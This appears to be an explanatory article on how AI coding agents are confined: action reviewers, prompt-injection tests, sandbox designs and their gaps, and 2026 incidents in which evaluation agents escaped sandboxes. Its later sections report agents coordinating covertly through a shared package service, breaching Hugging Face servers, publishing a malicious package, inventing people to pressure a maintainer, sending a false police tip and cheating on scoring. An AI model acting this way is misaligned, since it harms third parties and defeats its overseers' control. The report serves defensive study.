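- Soft denials cover other destructive or risky actions, and the organisation or the user can make exceptions to them.
- A user's request also overrides a soft denial, but only if it directly and specifically describes the action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, whereas "force-push this branch" does.

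This is a sensible way to sort requests, but the reviewer still has to interpret them, and its error in March was a misinterpretation. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unnecessary access various defences leave open, shows how much an explicit request from the user matters. The researchers had the agent propose particular tool calls. Auto mode denied some of the calls when the instruction to make them came from the system prompt, which a developer writes, but allowed every call when the same instruction came from the user.

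Letting a user's explicit order clear a soft denial is usually right when the files are the user's own. But a manager's order to delete workers' complaints is just as explicit and could also clear a soft denial, so only a hard denial or a separate rule would protect the workers.

### The study of 1,053 testers

A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions could still be better than the person it replaces. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer.

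Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The difference is far too large to be chance, and the decline over a session is good evidence of fatigue. The 13.6% is much weaker evidence of how developers treat their own code. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the project, and they may have reasonably assumed that a test environment was safe. A developer whose company's database is at risk would probably look more closely. Each person also saw only one planted prompt, which can't show how people behave over months or after a first scare.

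The test may also have favored the reviewer. A clearly dangerous command inserted into someone's session probably has little to do with what that person asked for, so the conversation contains less that the reviewer could mistake for consent. The study's published results also don't include how many harmless commands either side refused.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who approved each action let through 40.3% of the excessive ones, while a model reviewer let through about 46%. The actions concerned everyday matters such as email and purchases, and more than a third were excessive, so participants had reason to stay alert. In Anthropic's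 study, one prompt in a long session was dangerous, which is closer to real work. The share of problem actions that people catch seems to depend heavily on how common those actions are.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the sessions.

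Two outside firms tested the system for Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and no attempt succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of this result.

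The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed on his weblog that auto mode is better than constantly asking for confirmation. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection.

### The test with 128 ambiguous tasks

The main independent test of auto mode produced much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of administrative work: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The system contained jobs with similar names that belonged to other people or other tickets. The researchers decided in advance which items each request covered, and a model judged every action against that list. A human who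 checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

In April 2026, an agent in auto mode attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%). It also blocked about 20% of the legitimate actions.

Part of the failure comes from auto mode's design, which does not review edits inside the project folder. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored items, and all 51 harmful edits went through. Ji and colleagues don't think the agent was trying to evade the check, since it used the tool that was available. The reviewer also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did examine (70.3%).

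The results for auto mode now range from 19% to 94%, depending on the test:

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data leaks (Anthropic, March) | 1,000 | 94% |
| Planted commands (Anthropic, August) | 1,053 | 89% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic, March) | 52 | 83% |
| Ambiguous tasks, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 30% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 19% |

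These figures are consistent because "dangerous" has different meanings in the tests. A command that sends passwords to a stranger looks wrong in almost any context, while cancelling one job looks routine and may or may not be wrong, depending on who owns the job. The tool results showed who owned it, but the reviewer does not receive them. The reviewer seems to have reacted to how sweeping a command looked. It missed 94% of the harmful actions when the request named a single target and 78% when the request was broad, although the mix of tasks explains part of this difference.

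Ji and colleagues also deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, which makes errors more likely than in everyday work. Tasks that involve removing stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the overall miss rate would be 64%. Ji and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates for normal use, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since April. The test is best taken as evidence about requests where the user is vague and several targets look alike. Such requests are common enough in offices with shared systems that the result should worry anyone who runs agents there.

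Making the reviewer stricter would not solve this. In tasks that involved live or shared systems, the reviewer blocked a larger share of harmful actions than in other tasks, but its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 35%, so it was not much better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

### Harm that the command does not show

Sometimes even the full conversation lacks the fact needed to judge an action. For example, a programmer may ask an agent to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes the standard command. Depending on a file in the project, that command may delete only temporary files or the source code as well. A reviewer that reads only the command has to treat both cases alike.

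Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a reviewer called Caper that works from the effects of a command. It runs in four steps:

1. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's working environment, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent.
3. A program summarises what happened, such as which files changed, which credentials the command read and whether it tried to connect to the internet.
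4. A model compares this summary with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise the system restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool that looked harmless deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a matching task with the same request and command but a tool that really was harmless. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer in the same harness, the figure fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2% of the harmless tasks. The agent and the reviewer ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, so this tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

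A further comparison shows that the improvement came from the summary of effects. When Caper's reviewer had the whole conversation but no summary, it allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the summary, it allowed harm in 7.8% and blocked 1.0%.

The method suits actions that the system can undo, such as deleting a file. The trial run has to stay offline because the system can't recall an email or a payment. A program could also behave well during the trial and badly later, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

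### Codex Auto-review

Codex has a similar feature but uses it more sparingly. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer checks only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, such as reaching a blocked website or changing a file outside the permitted folders.

The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it normally receives tool results and the messages the agent has shown the user, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. For example, it could check who owns a job before deciding whether the agent may cancel it. It does not normally receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Its access to more information also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

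After a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer way to proceed or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, interrupt its work. The user can approve a single retry of a denied action, but the reviewer examines the action again and may still refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and asked the user three times. The reviewer's approval rate of 99% is higher than the 97% of Claude Code's human users, which shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

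The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and 99.3% in tests of three kinds of prompt injection. In the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against Codex with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when it had full access and no reviewer. The two companies' tests used different cases, so the percentages don't establish which reviewer is better. Trębacz and colleagues add that their reviewer could be misled by testers into approving commands, and that it would not reliably stop a model that hides its intentions.

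### Which actions should people still approve?

For the routine commands that make up most of an agent's work, a model is probably the better reviewer, since it checks the fiftieth prompt as closely as the first. But Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

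Claude Code's settings allow this division of work. Anthropic's documentation describes rules that always require the user's approval for certain commands, even in auto mode, and rules that block a command before it reaches the reviewer. These rules match the wording of a command, so the same action written another way may not be caught.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to help people stop excessive actions, even though it should leave them more attention for each prompt. Yan had a third group write rules in advance, marking actions such as spending money or deleting something as "allow", "ask" or "never". This cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the group stopped fewer excessive actions than participants who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that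 went ahead.

Giving people something concrete to check may help more. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent made to their code were less likely to readily approve destructive commands or access to secrets, though they may simply be more careful people. Still, a prompt that lists the five files a clean-up would delete, and shows that one has no other copy, gives even a tired user a reason to stop.

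## How does a sandbox confine an agent?

The problem of confining a program is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who gives private data to a program that somebody else owns. Engineers already knew how to keep such a program away from the customer's other files, but it might still pass the data it had received to its owner, usually without leaving a trace. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

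Data can get out in many ways. The program could write to a file that its owner can read, or hide information in the bill for its services. It could also vary its processor use, so that another program on the same machine can read the changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called paths that nobody intended for communication covert channels.

A totally isolated program could not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. A workable rule lets a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. Agent sandboxes follow much the same rule, since every program an agent starts inherits the agent's limits.

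Researchers who worried about very advanced AI later proposed to "box" it by keeping it on a sealed computer with at most a narrow channel for questions and answers. The main problem is that a system that can't affect anything outside its box is useless, but any answer it gives may influence the people who read it. Today's agents pose a milder form of this problem, because a coding agent has to change real files to be useful. A practical sandbox therefore has openings, and its designers try to control each one.

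### Six boundaries

Most of these controls rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file, start another program or use the network, a program has to send the kernel a request, known as a system call. The kernel can block that request.

A sandbox can limit which files an agent reads and changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write only to the project folder, a folder for temporary files and any folders the user adds. The operating system enforces this, through Seatbelt on Macs and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux, so a faulty clean-up command can't delete photos stored outside those folders. Commands also can't change some files inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings, because a command that could edit those settings could give itself more permissions. By default, however, commands can read nearly every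 file on the computer, including files that hold passwords.

Limits on processes and system calls stop an agent from getting around a restriction by having a script perform the blocked action. The operating system applies the sandbox to every program a command starts, and to every program those start in turn. Administrators can also limit which system calls programs may make. Docker, a common program for running containers, blocks about 44 system calls by default, and a custom filter can block more, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*. This leaves a malicious program fewer parts of the kernel to search for flaws.

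Claude Code lets sandboxed commands reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on. The proxy checks the name of the requested site against a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. Programs that aren't built to use the proxy, including most database software, can't connect even to an allowed site. This inconveniences their users but is safer than letting those programs bypass the proxy. The proxy's main weakness is that it normally relies on the site name the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore reach sites that are not on the list, and advises anyone who needs a stronger guarantee to install a proxy that inspects the contents of the traffic.

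Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need their own protection because whoever holds one can act as the user elsewhere. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user must name them. The user can withhold a credential entirely or, in many cases, mask it. With masking, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to sites the user has approved. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a similar system in which the proxy also removes the real value from any reply.

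An agent with a masked credential can't reveal the password, but it can still misuse the account. The web version of Claude Code reduces both risks. Anthropic keeps the user's real code-hosting credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy checks, for example, that the agent sends its changes only to the branch set up for the task.

Limits on computing resources protect the machine's other programs. A faulty program may fill the memory or start copies of itself until the computer freezes. A sample configuration from Anthropic limits a container to 2 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes. These limits do little to prevent data theft, since sending a password takes almost no memory.

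Finally, a sandbox can have a limited lifetime. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls, because it might collect a customer's data and disclose it later. The modern equivalent is deleting the sandbox after each session. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to securing agents that run in large groups of containers, warns that a sandbox shared by successive users can carry contamination from one session into the next. Using a new sandbox for every session is practical only if it starts quickly, so some operators keep a few ready in advance. Anything saved to a permanent folder remains after the sandbox is deleted, so Anthropic recommends that users review those folders after an agent has worked unattended.

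### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits which files an agent can change but leaves the network open, a hijacked agent could read the user's access keys and send them anywhere. Claude Code's default settings allow the agent to read those keys.

If the sandbox limits the network but not the files, the agent cannot contact a stranger's server directly, but it can alter a program or a settings file that the computer later uses without restrictions. That program would then make the connection for the agent.

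An exception on one side can therefore undo a limit on the other. For example, a user may exempt a tool that doesn't work inside the sandbox. If the tool takes its instructions from a project file, the agent can rewrite them, and the tool will carry them out with the user's full access. Anthropic recommends giving the tool access to one more folder or site instead, where that is enough.

### Four kinds of sandbox

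Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on.

A process-level sandbox such as Claude Code's runs programs directly on the user's system but restricts what they can do. A container gives the programs inside it their own view of the files, processes and network. Both use the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let a program escape.

gVisor adds a substitute kernel. It intercepts the system calls of the programs in a container and handles most of them itself. gVisor's documentation explains that the substitute runs as an ordinary program and may make only limited requests to the real kernel. An attacker would have to break gVisor first, and would then still have little access to the host.

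A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly endanger the host. An attacker would also need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, or in the devices it imitates.

The costs in this table come mainly from Anthropic's deployment guide.

| | Shares with the host | Cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level sandbox | The kernel, and the user's own programs and files within limits | Very little slowdown, simple to set up | A developer's own computer |
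| Container | The kernel | Little slowdown, but its strength depends on the settings | Organisations that already run their software in containers |
| gVisor | The hardware and a restricted part of the kernel | Almost none for pure calculation, but simple system calls take about twice as long and heavy opening and closing of files can be 10–200 times slower | Services that run untrusted code for many customers |
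| Virtual machine | The hardware, through the hypervisor | High in general, much lower for stripped-down versions | Work that requires a separate kernel, or users who can't judge commands |

According to gVisor's *Production guide*, gVisor is likely to slow databases and other work that uses storage or the network heavily, but to have little or no effect on the speed of work that mostly uses the processor. Installing packages means writing many small files, so a coding agent may well run more slowly when it installs them.

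Virtual machines now start faster and use less memory than they used to. Firecracker, a stripped-down type, can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory, according to Anthropic. *Tracekit Box* uses it to get the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job its own machine. However, a company's security software, which watches for suspicious activity on the host, can't see inside the virtual machine.

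Anthropic uses three of these designs and chooses among them partly based on who the user is. *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company's chat service runs code in gVisor containers on its own servers, where there are no user files to protect. Claude Code has a process-level sandbox because developers need their own tools and can usually read a command before approving it. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, since its users shouldn't have to judge shell commands.

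The virtual machine contains few of the user's own files beyond the folder the user has chosen. The user can make that folder read-only, fully writable, or writable without deletion. Under the last setting, an agent could not delete the only copy of a thesis in "drafts_old", but it could presumably still overwrite the file.

Making a sandbox harder to escape doesn't stop attacks that work without an escape. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service over the network doesn't need to escape, and that a sandbox doesn't replace a secure design.

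### An agent that installs packages

Suppose Noor runs a chess club's website and asks a coding agent to add a calendar. The agent needs to edit the project and install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code from a public registry. Its permissions, in plain words, could be:

- Files: read and change the project folder, except the files that configure the agent. Use a temporary folder. Read the system's programs, but nothing else in Noor's home folder.
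- Processes: run any program, under the same limits as the agent.
- Network: connect to the package registry and nowhere else.
- Credentials: none, because public packages need no password.
- Resources: 2 gigabytes of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes.
- Lifetime: one session, after which only the project folder remains.

Claude Code's sandbox has one layer for files and one for the network, and it can also protect credentials. A container or virtual machine around it would have to set the limits on resources and lifetime, while still letting the harness contact Anthropic's servers, where the model runs.

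The agent proposes a command that installs a calendar package. This action is allowed, and it goes as follows:

1. The harness starts the command inside the sandbox. It doesn't ask Noor, because she has chosen the mode in which sandboxed commands need no approval.
2. The installer asks the proxy for a connection to the registry. The registry is on the allow-list, so the proxy makes the connection.
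3. The installer downloads the package and writes it to the project folder, which the operating system permits.

Packages can also include a script that runs automatically during installation. Suppose a criminal has tampered with this package so that its script looks for Noor's access keys and sends them to the criminal's server. The script inherits the sandbox's limits because the installer started it. The operating system blocks it from opening the keys, which are in the closed part of Noor's home folder. If the script still tries to contact the server, a direct connection fails because there is no route, and the proxy blocks the request because the server is not on the list.

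An action reviewer that saw only the install command would have had no reason to block it, and Noor would probably have approved it too. The sandbox prevents the theft because it limits what the programs can do, no matter how harmless the command looks.

Noor's settings are stricter than the defaults, though. By default, the script could have read the keys. In manual mode, its attempt to contact an unknown server would have prompted Noor for a decision, and she might have assumed the installer needed the connection. A stricter setting makes the proxy refuse every site not on the list, without asking.

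### What Claude Code's sandbox leaves out

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, it reported that permission prompts had fallen by 84% in its internal use. The figure measures interruptions, not prevented harm, and Anthropic's employees may not be typical users. Fewer prompts are still a gain when people approve nearly all of them anyway, because the sandbox's limits don't depend on their attention.

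Many users don't have this protection. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and does not run directly on Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Macs, reports that most people who use coding agents run them without any sandbox, but acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal.

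Even when it is on, the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic lists several things that run outside it:

- The built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. If a user closes a folder to sandboxed commands, the file-reading tool can still open it unless another rule forbids that.
- Local connectors to other services, and commands that the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, have the user's full access.
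- When the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, and the user approves each application separately.
- Commands that the user has exempted run without any file or network limits.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may propose rerunning it outside. In manual mode the user decides whether to allow this, and in auto mode the action reviewer decides. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. This exception makes the sandbox much more practical, since some ordinary tools don't work inside it, but it also means that protection can again depend on a tired user or a fallible reviewer just after a command has hit a limit. Users and administrators can turn the exception off.

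Anthropic does not consider the command sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a standalone version of the sandbox, so that the same boundary also covers the file tools and connectors.

### Confinement and simulation

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that security engineers use "sandbox" to mean restricted permissions, the sense used here, while AI researchers also use it for simulators and supervised trials. A confined agent's actions have limited reach but are real, so a file it deletes from the project folder is gone. In a simulation, a program imitates the consequences, so a simulated robot can drop a cup without breaking a real one.

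Simulation mainly provides evidence about how an agent will behave, and confinement limits the damage if that evidence is misleading. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot arm that passes many simulated tests and then touches something unsafely in reality. The tests could not reveal the fault because the simulated gripper was idealised and the simulated clock had no delays.

They also describe a warehouse robot tested in a simulated warehouse with a real gripper. The gripper handles a real load in a guarded area, and a safety relay intervenes if the contact exceeds a set limit. Under their rule, a claim that a system is safe to release can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it depends on, so a thousand perfect simulated grasps would not support a claim about safe contact if nobody had measured the delays in the real controls.

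The reviewer Caper also falls between confinement and simulation, since it really runs a command but can discard the result.

The "ethical sandbox" is a design pattern that combines ethical constraints with sandboxing. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (2022) describes it as a way to run an unverified AI component, such as a vehicle's vision system, in an emulated environment. This environment duplicates the hardware and software the component needs and gives it no access to the rest of the system. The designers also set an "ethical margin", the highest probability they will tolerate of the component breaking the ethical requirements.

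*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers can use such a sandbox to learn whether a component behaves responsibly before releasing it widely. It also suggests a watchdog, a program that limits how long the component runs.

Setting a margin is easier than showing that a component stays within it. If the margin is one violation in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the component meets it (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers recognise any violation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot represent all of a system's behaviour or all its ethical effects. Any ethical judgement comes from the people who define the violations and examine the results, because the barriers of an ethical sandbox do not themselves enforce ethical rules.

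Simulation can also help while a system is running. Lu and colleagues describe an "ethical digital twin", a virtual copy that uses live data to assess the system's decisions and can raise an alarm before a harmful one takes effect. Winfield and colleagues built a wheeled robot that made similar predictions about its own actions. Such predictions serve as input to a runtime constraint but don't confine the system by themselves.

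### Harm through permitted channels

Noor's sandbox protected her keys but not her website. The installer has to write to the project folder, so the tampered package can put harmful code there. If Noor doesn't notice the code, she will publish it to the club's members.

Letting an agent contact a network address can be as dangerous as letting it access a folder. A third party reported to Anthropic that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on Anthropic's service. Cowork needs that service to function, so its address was on the allow-list, and the sandbox let the data out as designed. Anthropic concluded that an entry on an allow-list grants access to every function available at that address, including functions nobody had considered.

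Narrower permissions would prevent some of this, but many harmful actions use the same access that the legitimate task requires. A care robot needs a connection to alert the nurse, and the same connection could carry Irene's blood-sugar readings to Paul. Even a flawless sandbox cannot check whether Irene consented to this, because a network address does not include that information.

Lampson set this kind of harm aside. An untrusted program might do its job badly as well as leak data, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program. The customer would at least have the faulty output as evidence for a claim. An agent's faulty output, however, may be a message that somebody has already read.

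## Why have sandboxes failed, and what was changed afterwards?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations and people during tests. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. A typical exercise hides a secret string of characters, the flag, on a practice machine and asks the agent to retrieve it. The filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking would hide what it can do, so developers switch them off for these evaluations and rely mostly on the sandbox for protection.

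| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Through a shared internal service | July 19 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April onward | Connection left open by mistake | July 24 | July 30 |
| AISI, late July | Access granted on purpose | July 28 | August 4 |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident from January | Connection left open by mistake | August | September |
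| Anthropic, actions on real websites | Access granted on purpose | Late September | October 9 |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

For these evaluations, OpenAI gave each agent its own container without internet access. The agents still had to install software packages, so they could contact an internal service that fetched packages from the internet, and they all used the same password for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service to communicate with each other and to get out of the sandbox.

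The trouble started in training runs two months before the attack. On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get out of the sandbox through the package service, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for its own task left a note on the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that were supposed to work alone were using the service as a message board. They did this with the shared password, without exploiting a security flaw. By May 26, they had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service.

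Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that the evaluation could continue. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic brought down the package service. OpenAI rebuilt it, stopped giving new runs the shared password and blocked the flaws it knew about. The leaders overseeing the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating, and evaluations resumed on July 7. A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages and another unknown flaw that let them reach the internet.

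The agents then searched Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, for material about their evaluation. Between July 10 and 13, they used passwords they had found exposed online and further flaws to run programs on 41 of its servers. They copied four private code repositories and obtained some other internal data. Over the following days, they also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

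Tasks that the agents could not solve played a large part in the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness it named. The evaluation's creators had not intended to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is exploitable.

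About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Most had already obtained their flag by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and they hoped to learn more about the scoring at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

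### The open connection at Anthropic's testing partner

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected to the internet, so no agent had to break out. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag.

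The three incidents involved different models:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not get the flag from its fictional target, and then came across a real company with nearly the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In one run it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used stolen passwords from it to get further into that company's systems.
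- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of records that its first search had missed, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The agent tried to abort the task, but the harness was misconfigured and the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's computer and read one person's private information.

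### Tests with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

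AISI's sandbox had no safeguard to prevent agents from writing to strangers, though no agent tried to break into the institute's own systems.

The cases in Anthropic's October report were milder, and they came from ordinary evaluations and internal use as well. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. An unreleased model submitted a real government form in a task meant to use a practice copy. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool and used a flaw in the university's server to finish its calculation. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

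Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, and the police system had marked the tip as spam. The police were more concerned about the timing. The agent sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it on September 28. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials said on the day of the report that they now required AI companies to notify anyone affected by such an incident.

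### Four causes

Misconfiguration is the simplest cause. The environment at Irregular was supposed to be offline but was connected, and the abort command in the January run did not work. Such mistakes are easy to fix once noticed, but the connection stayed open from January to July, through many thousands of runs, because neither company checked it.

Shared services are a subtler problem. OpenAI's containers separated the agents from one another, but the package service reconnected them and also connected them to the outside. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the software company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents this access was entirely unnecessary. His criticism is fair for tasks whose packages OpenAI could have copied into the sandbox beforehand, but less fair for open-ended tasks, where nobody knows in advance which packages the agent will need.

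A sandbox can also fail because trusted software acts on what the agent produces. The package service had more access than the agents and carried out requests they had written. Hugging Face's servers leaked passwords when they automatically processed a dataset that an agent had uploaded. The security company's scanner installed Mythos 5's package because, Anthropic believes, it treated packages from the public registry as safe. Lampson's rule allows a confined program to call programs that the customer trusts, so the sandbox can fail if that trust is misplaced.

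The remaining cause is a model that can find a way around its sandbox and is inclined to look for one. The ability is fairly new. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. The inclination seems to come partly from training. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident had rewarded attempts to search for hidden files and scoring code, and that these attempts became more common during the run.

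To test this explanation, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which cheating was possible (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It then put the model into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, with flaws that were easy to exploit so that the test measured willingness rather than skill. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models in the same test attacked. This shows that training that rewards cheating can produce a model that behaves this way, but it doesn't prove that such training caused the real incidents.

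### Configuration error or misconduct?

In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The case for this view is fairly strong. The models had been told they were offline, the exercise required them to attack things, and realistic-looking targets are normal in such exercises. A properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still took this position after the September report, and argued that no model had decided to break out.

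By then Anthropic itself had changed its mind, conceding that in July it had relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed. A closer study pointed to two faults in the models, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue) and recklessness (continuing even when this could do harm).

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the date was 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment. Anthropic reran the model from points in the record with altered context. When the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic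 also showed individual tool results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier conversation. These copies, which had no task that depended on misreading the evidence, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. Unless the researchers questioned it, it raised the issue of authorisation in only 1.5% of reruns. When they interrupted it with questions, it said in 89% of cases that its target was a real company, and in 75% that it was authorised to attack. When they asked who had authorised it, it said every time that nobody had.

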